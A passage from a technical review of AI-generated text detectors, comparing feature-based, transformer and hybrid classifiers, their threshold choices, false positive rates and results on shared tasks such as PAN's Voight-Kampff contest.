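Macro F1 is much lower on an unseen model family (0.624) than on an unseen kind of text (0.800), but much of that gap probably comes from the make-up of the test sets. The full test set has about 28,700 human texts and 31,100 machine texts (roughly 1,040 per generator). Another test, limited to the OpenAI and LLaMA models, had 2,403 human texts and 750 machine texts, so the single-family tests probably kept all the human texts as well. F1 for the machine class falls when machine texts are rare, even if the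 detector is no worse.

The scores fit this explanation, since for unseen families they rise with the number of models in the family. They are 0.527 and 0.562 for the two families with two models, 0.594 and 0.610 for those with three, and 0.670, 0.692 and 0.715 for the larger FLAN-T5, LLaMA and OPT families. With equal numbers of texts per model, a detector that caught every machine text and wrongly flagged a third of the human ones would score about 0.55 on EleutherAI's two models and 0.73 on OPT's nine, close to the reported 0.527 and 0.715.

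AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of human and AI texts. It fell by 2.8 points when the model family was new and by 2.2 points when the kind of text was new, so the two shifts damaged the ranking almost equally. A false positive rate near a third would still make the detector useless to a school.

The results behind these averages varied widely by kind of text. When the classifier had not seen a kind of text in training, macro F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.698 on very short stories but rose slightly on scientific writing, from 0.913 to 0.925. The collections with the largest drops also differed most from the rest in length and similar surface counts.

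El Attar and colleagues also tested the classifier on four new collections, with machine texts by GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.6-sol. Against the same human texts, AUROC was 0.923 for GPT-4 and 0.843 for GPT-5.6-sol. The classifier separated GPT-5.6-sol from human writers perfectly on news, but its AUROC was only 0.758 on summaries of dialogues. One new model can't establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect newer generators to be easier to detect.

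### Three measures of vocabulary

To find out which features mattered, the team removed one group at a time and retrained the classifier. Without the three lexical richness features, macro F1 fell from 0.832 to 0.689 in the mixed test and from 0.811 to 0.575 on the four new collections. Removing any other group lowered macro F1 by at most 1.5 points in either test.

The other feature groups raised the score on some tests and lowered it on others. Removing the 47 sentence-structure features, for example, improved the score on unseen commonsense passages by 3.0 points and lowered it on unseen Reddit explanations by 4.4. Removing the lexical richness features lowered the score for every unseen model family, by 3 to 18 points, and for every unseen kind of text, by 2 to 28.

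A classifier that used only the three vocabulary features scored 0.894 on the four new collections, compared with 0.811 for one that used all 284. On the mixed in-distribution test, the classifier with all 284 features did better, scoring 0.832 compared with 0.780.

The first of the three is the type-token ratio. The second is *lexical density*, the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The third counts *hapax legomena*, which here are words that occur only once in the whole collection of training or test texts, so a word used once in an essay doesn't count if it also appears in another.

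The sandwich and timetable passages from the first section can serve as a collection of two texts. In the sandwich passage, 12 of the 28 words, or 0.43, are content words: "bus", "late", "stood", "shelter", "wet", "sandwich", "dog", "spoke", "then", "dog", "ate" and "sandwich". "Was" is not a content word because taggers treat it here as an auxiliary.

| Measure | Sandwich passage | Timetable passage |
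|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Lexical density | 12/28 = 0.43 | 14/28 = 0.50 |
| Words that occur once in the two passages together | 11 | 8 |

The last row would change if the collection grew, because "spoke" and "passengers" are each unique among two passages but would not be among a thousand. A teacher with a single essay has no collection to count in, so a detector would need a fixed reference collection. El Attar and colleagues counted separately in their training and test texts, which differ in size, so the same essay could get different values in each.

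Differences in text length can also distort comparisons of type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total. The team gives the example of a human football report with 978 tokens and a ratio of 0.276, and a LLaMA-13B version with 160 tokens and a ratio of 0.675. Length alone could explain this gap, because the number of distinct words grows very roughly with the square root of a text's length. The human report has about 270 distinct words, so by that rule 160 tokens of it would contain about 270 × √(160/978) = 109, and LLaMA's text has 108.

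Length can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier got much worse when the team removed the vocabulary features, even though it still had six direct counts of length. The three features may work because a classifier can learn how varied a text should be for its length.

### How a feature changes direction

A linear classifier gives each feature one weight, whose sign depends on whether human or machine texts had the higher average for that feature in training. If the order is reversed in the test texts, the feature pushes the classifier toward the wrong answer.

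Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, report feature averages that show such a reversal. They computed 38 features for texts from two contests, PAN and one from the COLING conference. The PAN texts consist of essays, news and fiction, while the COLING texts include Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and scientific papers. In the PAN texts, modal verbs such as "might" and "should" make up 1.5% of the words in human writing and 0.9% in machine writing. In the COLING texts, they make up 1.2% in human writing and 1.4% in machine writing.

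A classifier trained on the PAN texts would learn that a modal verb share above about 1.2% indicates a human author. In the COLING texts, the average machine text is above that threshold and the average human text is at it, so the feature would make machine texts look more human. The machine share is 0.5 points higher in COLING than in PAN and the human share is 0.3 points lower, probably because novels and old fiction use modal verbs differently from Wikipedia.

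Changing the generator can have the same effect even when the human texts stay the same. Fröhling and Zubiaga's detector fell below chance when GPT-2's sampling method was changed, probably because the human average lay between the outputs of the two methods, so a weight learned from one was wrong for the other.

Training on both kinds of output doesn't solve the problem for a linear classifier, since a single weight can't be positive for one and negative for the other. A smaller experiment by El Attar and colleagues suggests that this matters. When they trained on Reddit posts from all 30 generators and tested on a separate set of posts by GPT, LLaMA and Mistral models, AUROC was 0.553, hardly better than guessing. When they trained only on the OpenAI and LLaMA posts and tested on GPT and LLaMA, it was 0.912. The difference is large, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because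 the second test left out Mistral.

Some reversals come from the way a feature is measured. The type-token ratio seems to change direction in Pudasaini and colleagues' data:

| Collection | Average words, human / machine | Type-token ratio, human / machine | Human ratio adjusted to machine length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 695 / 575 | 0.555 / 0.590 | 0.61 |
| COLING | 260 / 238 | 0.626 / 0.608 | 0.65 |
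| Ghostbuster | 587 / 476 | 0.494 / 0.494 | 0.55 |

Machine texts look more varied than human texts in the first collection, less varied in the second and equally varied in the third, a set of essays, news and creative writing. The last column uses the square-root rule to estimate the human ratio if the human texts were as short as the machine ones. With this adjustment, human writing is more varied in all three. The adjustment is crude because it uses averages, but it suggests that lexical richness may be steadier than the raw ratio, which would support El Attar and colleagues' finding.

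Without any adjustment, machine texts in all three collections had less variation in sentence length and lower Flesch scores than human texts. The size of the gap still varied a lot. Sentence-length variation was 14.7 for human texts and 8.6 for machine texts in the PAN collection, but 8.9 and 7.9 in the COLING collection, so a threshold set on PAN would misclassify most of the human texts in COLING as machine-written.

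### Explaining individual verdicts

Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP to find out which features a trained classifier relies on, since averages don't show this. For each text, SHAP divides the difference between the classifier's score and its average score among the features. A feature's share is the change in the score when its value is added to those already known, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. For example, if the average score is 0.62 and an essay scores 0.92, the paragraph count might contribute +0.20, compression +0.12 and sentence variation −0.02, which add up to the difference of 0.30.

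The classifier trained on the PAN texts relied most on the diversity of parts of speech, while the one trained on the COLING texts relied most on the number of paragraphs and how well the text compresses. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned patterns specific to each collection.

The paragraph count supports that conclusion. The human texts that the best COLING classifier, a random forest, identified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the machine texts it identified correctly had a median of one. The human texts it wrongly flagged also had a median of one. The classifier had learned to treat a single block of text as machine-written, so a student who pastes an essay without line breaks would risk being wrongly flagged.

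The evidence for the PAN classifier is weaker because its top-listed feature seems to have been calculated in two ways. The team defines this feature, the diversity of parts of speech, as the entropy of the tags. With 17 standard tags, entropy can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1, and even 50 finer tags would allow only 5.6. The average in PAN is 2.3 for human text and 2.2 for machine text, but in COLING it is about 12.0 for both. A classifier trained on PAN would therefore receive impossible values on COLING, and some of its failure there may come from a calculation error.

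F1 also makes these classifiers look better than they are. The random forest's F1 on the COLING test texts was about 0.80. It caught 6,141 of the 6,280 machine texts but also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones, a false positive rate of 74%. A program that labelled every text as machine-written would get an F1 of 0.77.

Transfer between the two collections did not work well in either direction. Classifiers trained on PAN got F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.77 on COLING, and those trained on COLING got 0.78 to 0.83 on PAN. Machine texts make up nearly two thirds of both collections, so labelling everything as machine-written would score about 0.77 or 0.78 on either one. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may produce classifiers that generalise better, but the classifiers trained on it scored little better than this baseline.

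They also tested machine texts from three generators released after both collections. The best PAN classifier missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts and under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The random forest missed 3% of GPT-5.2's texts and 18% of Gemini's, even though it readily flags human writing as machine-generated. This suggests that its features do not indicate machine authorship in general.

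### One generator, three briefs

A feature can also change with the instructions given to the generator. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026), four language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks. Each task came as a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief that told the model to avoid typical features of machine text. The model and task were the same within each set of texts, so any difference in score must come from the brief or from chance.

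Kirichenko scored the texts using a style index with preset weights, a logistic regression, perplexity under a Russian language model, and a chatbot judge. Telling the models to avoid machine-like features lowered the style index by 1.8 points out of 100. The regression and perplexity scores also moved towards "human", but the chatbot judge's scores moved slightly towards "machine".

The style index is a weighted sum, so the change can be divided exactly between its parts. Formatting features, such as headings and lists, lowered the index by 3.4 points, and the other style features raised it by 1.7. An index without formatting rose by 2.0 points, which would mean the request to sound less like a machine made the prose more machine-like, but the regression without formatting features showed no clear change in either direction.

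The reversal caused by formatting is well supported, because it follows from arithmetic on the same texts. The judge's disagreement is much weaker evidence, because its scores moved by half a point on a 100-point scale and 86% of them took one of only two values. All the effects are small. Kirichenko developed the style index, though the paper also reports the results that count against it.

The study gives a more serious warning about the collections, in which no source supplied both human and machine texts. The human texts came from websites and archives, and the machine texts came from the four generators. A classifier given only the name of the source reached a median AUROC of 1.000, slightly above the 0.997 of the 22 style features. The style classifier could therefore have learned to recognise sources, and its high score doesn't show how well it would do on a website that contains both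 kinds of text.

Two tests show that the detector had learned to rely on incidental features of texts. When Kirichenko lengthened texts by repeating some of their sentences, 109 of 464 verdicts changed, all towards "human". Repeated sentences had appeared almost only in human training texts, mostly because of errors in extracting those texts from web pages. In the second test, removing the markers for bold type from one machine-written document made the software treat its headings as ordinary prose. All six classifiers that scored the document had given it a machine probability of at least 0.97, and all six now gave it 0.23 or less. Across the 60 documents in this test, the same change reversed only about 2% of verdicts.

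### Do the same shifts throw off transformers?

A transformer has no fixed list of features, but it can still learn that machine texts use fewer past tenses or more passives. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, tested whether such differences predict where transformer detectors fail. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa separately on each combination of seven generators, six types of prompt and four kinds of text (abstracts, news, reviews and answers to questions). The prompts specified the length, and the team removed giveaways such as "Certainly!" and bullet points.

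The detectors were almost perfect on texts like those they had trained on. Most prompt changes reduced accuracy only slightly, but it fell to between 80% and 89% when the prompt contained three human-written examples to imitate. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. Accuracy was lowest when the kind of text changed, falling as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news, where guessing would give 50%.

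Xia and colleagues then measured 80 linguistic features. For each one, they subtracted the gap between human and machine texts in the test set from the gap in the training set. They correlated this shift with the detector's accuracy across all pairs of training and test sets. A correlation coefficient of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

For new generators, the strongest correlation was 0.42, between DeBERTa's accuracy and the share of past-tense verbs. That accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. RoBERTa's strongest correlation, 0.39, was with a different feature, the pronoun "it". For new kinds of text, where the losses were greatest, the strongest correlation was 0.30, for the passive voice. None of the correlations for new kinds of text remained significant after the team corrected for having tested 80 features.

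The method may miss part of the effect because it keeps the sign of the shift. Suppose a detector trained on abstracts fails on news, and one trained on news fails equally badly on abstracts. The shift in passives is positive in one case and equally negative in the other. Accuracy is low in both, so the correlation is zero even if passives caused every error. Using the absolute size of the shift would be a fairer test.

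A more direct comparison is possible with El Attar and colleagues' data. They fine-tuned Longformer, a transformer built for long inputs, on the same texts as their feature-based classifier:

| Detector | AUROC, familiar texts | AUROC, new collections and generators | Macro F1, familiar texts | Macro F1, new collections and generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.985 | 0.892 | 0.907 | 0.703 |
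| Linear classifier, 284 features | 0.969 | 0.883 | 0.832 | 0.811 |

Longformer and the feature-based classifier both lost about nine points of AUROC on the new texts, so their ability to rank texts declined about equally. At the default threshold, however, Longformer's F1 fell by 20 points and the feature-based classifier's by only two, because that threshold no longer suited Longformer's scores.

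Both kinds of detector therefore perform worse after the same changes of material, though probably through different features of the text. They may differ in how well they handle new generators. The performance of Baidya and colleagues' RoBERTa barely dropped on five unseen generators when the questions were familiar, whereas El Attar and colleagues' feature-based classifier lost slightly more from a new generator family than from a new kind of text. A proper comparison would require testing Longformer on each left-out family and each left-out kind of text, using the same texts that the feature-based classifier received.

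## Adding features to a transformer and fixing the threshold in advance

A *hybrid detector* gives one classifier both a transformer's representation of a text and hand-crafted features. Researchers hope the features will stay useful on new material where the transformer's clues fail. One research group tested this twice in 2026. In May it reported that adding 30 features made its detectors more reliable on unfamiliar texts. In October, in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), it compared a larger detector with and without such features and dropped them.

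### One threshold for every test

In the May experiments, the team trained its detectors on HC3 Plus, which Su, Wu and colleagues (2023) built by adding translations, news summaries and paraphrases to HC3's questions and answers. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the machine half of the additions. The English training set has 148,040 texts, half of them written by humans.

The team then tried every threshold from 0.10 to 0.90, in steps of 0.01, on 11,678 texts that it had kept out of training, and chose the one with the highest balanced accuracy. It used that threshold in every later test, whatever the subject or generator.

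Many papers instead pick the best threshold for each test collection, which requires knowing which test texts are human. A school checking essays doesn't know that. Baidya and colleagues' DeBERTa might have worked on ELI5 with a different threshold, but finding it would also have required knowing which texts were human.

Retuning can also shift errors between human and machine texts while barely changing balanced accuracy. When the team retuned one detector for the reworded, translated and summarised texts, it recognised more human texts but caught fewer machine ones, and balanced accuracy rose by only 0.48 points.

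Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly flagging human texts and missing machine texts. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* also fixes thresholds in advance, for eight detectors, but chooses them to catch as many machine texts as possible while flagging at most 5% of the human texts set aside for the purpose. Its own detector caught 78.9% of machine texts with a false positive rate of 4.95%. The May detectors had no such limit, and on new material they flagged far more than 5% of human texts.

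### Plain transformers under this rule

RoBERTa without added features had a balanced accuracy of 99.5% on HC3 Plus's ordinary answers and 86.6% on its paraphrased, translated and summarised texts. Translations probably account for most of that drop. Su and colleagues' own RoBERTa, trained on the same collection, was 99% accurate on summaries and 97% on paraphrases but only 71% on translations. A translator has to keep the meaning of the original sentence, so ChatGPT's version is often close to the human one.

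The team then tested the detectors on M4, a collection by Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023). The English part they used has 12,583 human and 66,183 machine texts of five types: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, Reddit answers, arXiv abstracts and peer reviews. All the generators date from 2023 or earlier, so M4 tests the detectors on new subjects and unfamiliar old models. RoBERTa's balanced accuracy averaged 77.9% over the five types.

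BERT tended to mistake AI text for human writing, while RoBERTa often mistook human writing for AI text and recognised only 48% of the human Wikipedia articles. The same happened on AI-Text-Detection-Pile, a public collection of 1.39 million texts. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that BERT recognised about 89% of the human texts and 62% of the machine ones there, while RoBERTa recognised about 40% and 90%. Both models had the same training texts and the same rule for choosing a threshold, so a buyer couldn't have predicted from the validation scores which detector would wrongly flag more human texts.

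### How the features join the transformer

The team computed 62 features in eight groups: 8 for perplexity under GPT-2, 10 for entropy, 6 for burstiness (how unevenly things such as punctuation or long sentences are spread), 10 for repetition, 8 for vocabulary, 6 for coherence between sentences, 6 readability formulas and 8 simple measures of style.

It scored each feature on the training texts by its *mutual information* with the label, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about who wrote the text, and by the size of its correlation with the label. It then divided each score by the highest score of its kind, averaged the two and kept the 30 features with the highest averages. Because it used only training texts for this, chance patterns in the test texts couldn't influence the selection.

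The chosen features are scaled by subtracting the median and dividing by the spread of the middle half of the training values, which limits the effect of extreme texts. A small network then gives each feature a weight that differs from text to text:

u = W₂ · relu(W₁ · f)

a_i = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_30))

z = P(a_1 f_1, a_2 f_2, …, a_30 f_30)

Here f is the list of 30 scaled features, W₁ and W₂ are learned grids of weights, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line turns the 30 results into positive weights that sum to 1. P is another small network, which converts the weighted features into 128 numbers. (Some steps that only keep training stable are left out.)

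Suppose there are three features instead of 30, and u is 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first feature is sentence-length variation and its scaled value is −1.8, as in the timetable passage, it contributes 0.67 × −1.8 = −1.2. The same feature could get a weight near zero in another text.

The detector joins the 128 numbers to the transformer's 768-number summary vector, and a small final network turns these 896 numbers into scores for "human" and "machine". The transformer and the added parts train together. However, the weighting network receives only the features, so it can't use the transformer's representation of the text to, for example, give sentence length little weight in a scientific abstract.

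Checking 1,000 texts took 45 to 55 seconds on an RTX 4090, or about 50 ms each. That is many times slower than a plain RoBERTa on the same GPU.

### Results by text type and generator

The team added the features to BERT and to DeBERTa-v3-base, a model of similar size. On HC3 Plus's ordinary answers the DeBERTa hybrid reached 99.5%, and on the harder texts 87.2%, so it was hardly better than plain RoBERTa on familiar material. On M4 the balanced accuracies were:

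| Text type | Number of texts | BERT with features | DeBERTa with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 17,033 | 90.0% | 74.5% |
| WikiHow | 18,001 | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| Reddit | 19,220 | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| arXiv abstracts | 20,996 | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Peer reviews | 3,516 | 76.3% | 93.0% |
| Average of the five | | 81.9% | 82.4% |

DeBERTa's half-point lead comes entirely from the peer reviews, which make up less than 5% of the texts. On the other four types of text, BERT averages 83.3% and DeBERTa 79.7%. DeBERTa's good result on Reddit is also weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because those answers come from the forum that supplied most of HC3.

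The team then trained DeBERTa again and made each mistake on a human text count 1.5 times as much as a mistake on a machine text. The next table gives the share of texts that each version labelled correctly. The last two rows are calculated from the others:

| Author of the text | BERT with features | DeBERTa with features | DeBERTa with features, human errors weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.0% | 69.4% | 81.4% |
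| ChatGPT | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Davinci (GPT-3.5) | 84.7% | 95.5% | 89.4% |
| Cohere | 90.2% | 98.2% | 93.5% |
| FLAN-T5 | 80.3% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Dolly | 65.4% | 87.0% | 73.5% |
| Dolly 2 (WikiHow only) | 48.8% | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| BLOOMZ | 29.8% | 79.8% | 94.6% |
| LLaMA (586 peer reviews) | 12.8% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| All machine texts | 72.8% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, all texts together | 82.9% | 80.4% | 86.0% |

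All three detectors catch nearly all text by ChatGPT, which also generated the AI text they were trained on. BERT misses most of BLOOMZ's output, which Wang and colleagues also found to be unlike that of other generators. DeBERTa catches much more of it, but its unweighted version wrongly flags three in ten human texts as AI-generated.

The May paper's main result is the 86.0% in the last column, which it rounds down to 85.9%. Retraining with five random seeds gave 83.15 ± 1.04%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 86.0% is calculated on all the texts pooled together and the 83.15% is an average over the five text types. The paper's best model scored 84.5% when averaged over types, so about half of the difference probably comes from the averaging method and the rest from a lucky run.

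Even the best version is a poor basis for accusing anyone of using AI. It flags 18.6% of M4's human texts, which would mean about 168 of 900 human-written essays. Over the five seeds, it correctly classified 80 ± 4.6% of human texts, so retraining the same detector could add or remove dozens of false accusations.

It is also unclear how independent the M4 result is. The weighted version did slightly worse than the unweighted one on HC3 Plus's harder texts (86.9% against 87.2%) and only slightly better on the ordinary answers. If the team chose the weighted version because of its M4 score, M4 was no longer an independent test, even though the threshold came from HC3 Plus.

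### Features or a better transformer?

The DeBERTa hybrid scored 83.15%, about five points above plain RoBERTa's 77.9%. The May experiments can't show exactly how much of that gain came from the added features and how much from the switch to DeBERTa, because they include no DeBERTa without features. That comparison matters because a plain fine-tuned model can outperform a more specialised detector. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* fine-tuned ordinary RoBERTa on the training texts of several specialised detectors. One of these, built for peer reviews, caught 63.5% of GPT-4o's reviews at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the ordinary RoBERTa caught all of them.

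Adding the features to BERT improved its results on every test collection and every M4 text type. The largest gain was 6.2 points, on arXiv abstracts. The gains on the other four text types were smaller, so the average gain must be between 1.2 and 6.2 points. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa while keeping the features raised the average score over the text types by half a point, which is well within the variation between seeds, but lowered the score on all texts pooled by 2.5 points.

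In these experiments, adding features improved the measured results more than changing the transformer did, though weighting errors on human-written text helped as much as either. Pooled balanced accuracy rose from 80.4% to 86.0% when the team introduced this weighting. Switching to DeBERTa mostly changed which mistakes the detector made.

The team also trained versions with only one group of features and versions with one group removed:

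| Group | Balanced accuracy on M4 with only this group | Change when this group is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 83.2% | −1.65 points |
| Vocabulary | not given | −1.52 |
| Style | not given | −1.04 |
| Perplexity | 80.8% | −0.79 |
| Coherence | 82.9% | not given |
| Repetition | 81.7% | not given |

The detector with only the readability formulas scored 83.15%, the same as the full 30-feature detector's average over five seeds. It recognised 90% of human texts, compared with 80% for the full detector. It used at most six features, all computed from counts of letters, syllables, words and sentences. Perplexity, the only group that needs a second transformer, contributed the least of the four groups that the team removed. The importance of vocabulary fits El Attar and colleagues' results, but most of these differences are between one and two times the variation between seeds, so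 the order of the groups could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

DeBERTa may transfer better in some respects because its third version, like ELECTRA, was trained to spot replaced words. Wang and colleagues found that ELECTRA coped better than RoBERTa with new kinds of text. After training on Wikipedia articles by Davinci, ELECTRA was 87.9% accurate on Reddit answers, while RoBERTa was close to chance. RoBERTa did better with new generators. Across pairs of training and test generators, it averaged 95.9% on arXiv abstracts and 99.4% on Wikipedia, compared with 72.5% and 76.6% for ELECTRA. DeBERTa's strong results on BLOOMZ don't fit that pattern, so its training method can't fully explain them.

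### The comparison with the features switched off

The October detector uses DeBERTa-v3-large and was trained on 1.55 million texts from HC3 Plus, M4, MAGE and RAID, with some newer texts that Mady and colleagues generated. With the same data and settings, the larger model raised balanced accuracy from 94.6% to 96.6%, which removes more than a third of the errors.

The features enter differently this time. The network multiplies the whole block of projected features by a single number g between 0 and 1 before joining it to the transformer's vector:

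joined vector = [h, g × f′]

Here h is the transformer's summary and f′ is the projected feature list. The network can use g to reduce the weight of all the features together, but not to give readability more weight than perplexity.

Mady and colleagues trained four pairs of detectors, identical within each pair except for the features, and sent all eight to RAID's official hidden test. The pairs differ in whether the training texts and the test texts went through a cleaning program that undoes tricks such as Cyrillic letters posing as Latin ones. The table gives detection rates:

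| Training texts | Test texts | At 5% false positives: with features / without | At 1% false positives: with features / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 98.8% / 98.5% | 87.5% / 94.5% |
| Cleaned | As found | 92.8% / 86.1% | 75.6% / 79.5% |
| As found | As found | 98.8% / 98.4% | 93.6% / 93.8% |
| As found | Cleaned | 99.0% / 99.0% | 94.7% / 96.6% |

Adding features lowered detection by up to seven points at 1% false positives. At 5%, the detectors with features did as well or slightly better in three of the four pairs and 6.6 points better in the other, although Mady and colleagues describe the effect as negative in every condition. The features seem to give a few human texts very high scores, which hardly matters at a loose threshold but does much more harm at a strict one. The strict threshold matters more for a school.

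Mady and colleagues conclude that the features make no difference on text like the training data and worsen detection on other text. This doesn't strictly contradict the May result, because their transformer was bigger and trained on ten times as many texts from four varied collections, so it had less to gain from six readability formulas than a BERT trained on HC3 Plus alone. More varied training texts and a larger model are worth trying first. Features are worth adding only if a test with and without them shows a gain at the false positive rate the user will tolerate.

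The RAID figures use a separate threshold for each kind of text, which the official procedure sets to flag exactly 5% or 1% of the human texts of that kind. Mady and colleagues also report a result with one fixed threshold, an average balanced accuracy of 93.1% on HC3 Plus and MAGE, but their training data included texts from both collections.

### Two other hybrids

In a smaller study a year earlier, *Multi-Hierarchical Feature Detection for Large Language Model Generated Text*, Zhang and Xie (2025) concluded that modern transformers already capture most of what grammatical and probability features offer. They added grammatical features from spaCy and probabilities from GPT-2 to DeBERTa. The hybrid was 89.7% accurate on one collection and 90.3% on another, about half a percentage point above a BERT detector. It took 485 ms per text, compared with 115 ms for BERT. Of the 485 ms, DeBERTa took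 120, the grammatical features 180, GPT-2 125 and combining them 60.

But in their own breakdown, DeBERTa alone was 84.8% accurate, so the added parts raised accuracy by about five points. The gain over BERT looks small only because their DeBERTa alone was 4.5 points less accurate than BERT. This is odd for a larger and newer model and suggests that its training went badly, which could easily happen with fewer than 1,600 question-and-answer samples in each collection.

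In *AI-generated Text Detection*, Abburi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) combined the output of an existing RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text, a summary of the text's meaning from a transformer called E5, and 11 features, including average sentence length, the share of verbs and the number of words used only once. In a contest on *New York Times* articles and imitations by six language models, the combined detector scored an F1 of 0.994. An earlier version that used token-by-token probabilities instead of the 11 features scored 0.949, about the same as a version with only RoBERTa and E5, suggesting that the features added about 0.045 to the F1 score.

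The other entries make that figure look much less convincing. The hybrid came fifth of eleven, according to *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Two systems that gave features to XGBoost scored 0.996 and 0.995, and the winner, DeBERTa without any hand-crafted features, scored 1.000. *Sarang at DEFACTIFY 4.0* (Trivedi and Sivanesan, 2025), which describes the winning system, reports that three sizes of DeBERTa trained on the original texts scored 0.952, 0.999 and 0.952, from smallest to largest. The choice of size therefore changed the result as much as the 11 features had. With random junk words inserted into every training text, all three sizes scored at least 0.998.

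All of Abburi and colleagues' versions scored 1.0 on the validation texts, so the contest's hidden texts must have differed from the training texts in some way that kept several systems at around 0.95. Junk words, a change of model size and sentence statistics all happened to fix the problem. The collection also seems easy. Two of the samples that Trivedi and Sivanesan print contain "Slideshow controls", text left over from a newspaper's web page that a careful detector shouldn't need. Because six texts in seven are machine-written, labelling everything "machine" would score about 0.79 under the contest's weighted F1.

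### Against Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR

The May study also put existing detectors through the same protocol, choosing their thresholds on HC3 Plus and testing them on M4:

| Detector | Average balanced accuracy on M4 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa with features | 84.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 77.3% |
| Log-rank with GPT-2 | 73.2% |
| RADAR | 67.8% |

*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) needs no labelled training texts. It uses a language model to compute the probability of each word in the text, then compares the total with the typical total for words sampled from the model. Machine text, unlike human text, tends to score higher than these sampled alternatives. Log-rank uses the position of each word in the model's list of likely next words.

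RADAR learns from labelled texts, although the study counts it among the detectors that don't. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained its RoBERTa-large detector and a paraphrasing model against each other. The paraphraser earns a reward when the detector classifies its rewritten machine text as human, and the detector then trains on human texts, the original machine texts and the rewritten ones. On text from eight open models, RADAR's average AUROC was 0.856, and 0.857 after GPT-3.5-Turbo had reworded the machine texts. The best of the other detectors scored 0.651 on the reworded texts. In exchange for this robustness, RADAR lost a little accuracy on unaltered text, which makes up most of M4.

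The 7.2-point lead over Fast-DetectGPT comes from the hybrid's best run, and averaging over five seeds reduces it to 5.9 points. The protocol also favours the hybrid because Fast-DetectGPT's scores are based on word probabilities and are sensitive to text length. Many texts in HC3 Plus are single sentences, while those in M4 had to have at least 1,000 characters.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tests how well a threshold set at one text length works at another. It set a threshold for Binoculars on 200-token texts so that 5% of human texts would be flagged. On 10-token texts, the same threshold flagged 29%. The same test on a detector based on plain log-likelihood flagged only 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length in advance kept the average share of human texts flagged at 5%, and a school could do this with old essays cut to several lengths. Short texts are still hard to judge,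 since none of the three detectors in the study caught 80% of machine texts at any length up to 200 tokens.

### New generators and new human writers

The May team kept its threshold of 0.60 for some further tests of the DeBERTa hybrid. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate new answers to HC3 Plus's questions, and the detector caught 99.6% of the 23,463 answers. The detector caught only 82.7% of 1,000 answers from the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro. The questions came from the training collection, so the drop comes from the generator alone.

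The detector did worse on human writing, recognising 75.6% of 469,008 paragraphs from pre-2022 arXiv papers as human and wrongly flagging nearly a quarter. It caught 96.6% of the machine texts on similar subjects. The team reports a balanced accuracy of 81.1%, but the average of those two rates is 86.1%.

The hybrid had the best score on M4, but plain BERT, the oldest transformer in the study, did better on AI-Text-Detection-Pile, where the human texts came from a different source. On that dataset, the hybrid correctly identified 88% of machine texts but only 56% of human ones, for a balanced accuracy of 71.9% and an AUROC of 0.815. BERT had a balanced accuracy of about 76% and an AUROC of 0.876.

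## A contest on hidden texts: the PAN shared task

In most of the experiments so far, the people who built a detector also chose its test texts. In a *shared task*, organisers give every team the same problem and keep the test texts hidden. PAN, a workshop series on writing style and text forensics, has run such a contest on AI-generated text every year since 2024. It is called Voight-Kampff, after the test for replicants in the film *Blade Runner*. In 2024 teams received pairs of texts and had to pick the human one, which proved easy. Since 2025 they have had to judge each text alone.

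### How the contest works

Teams submit a program instead of a list of answers. Under the rules in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025), the organisers run the program on their own platform without internet access. The program must score each text from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 means "machine" and exactly 0.5 means "undecided". It must judge each text on its own, which would rule out El Attar and colleagues' count of words that occur only once in the whole test collection.

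A paper's own test split usually comes from the same distribution as its training data, and the researchers can check their score, adjust the detector and test again. PAN's teams couldn't tune a threshold on the test texts and didn't know which generators or disguises the organisers had added.

According to *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the human texts were excerpts from 19th-century novels, news articles from 2021 and essays by volunteers. GPT-4o summarised each essay and listed its author's stylistic habits. Other models then wrote new essays from these notes, with instructions to copy the habits. The organisers used fourteen models in all and kept the texts by OpenAI's o1 models out of the training set.

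The test still has limits. PAN had announced that the test texts would come from the same domain as the training texts, so most of the subjects were familiar. Teams could also submit several programs, and the ranking shows only each team's best test result, which inflates the scores of teams with many attempts.

### How the mean score is built

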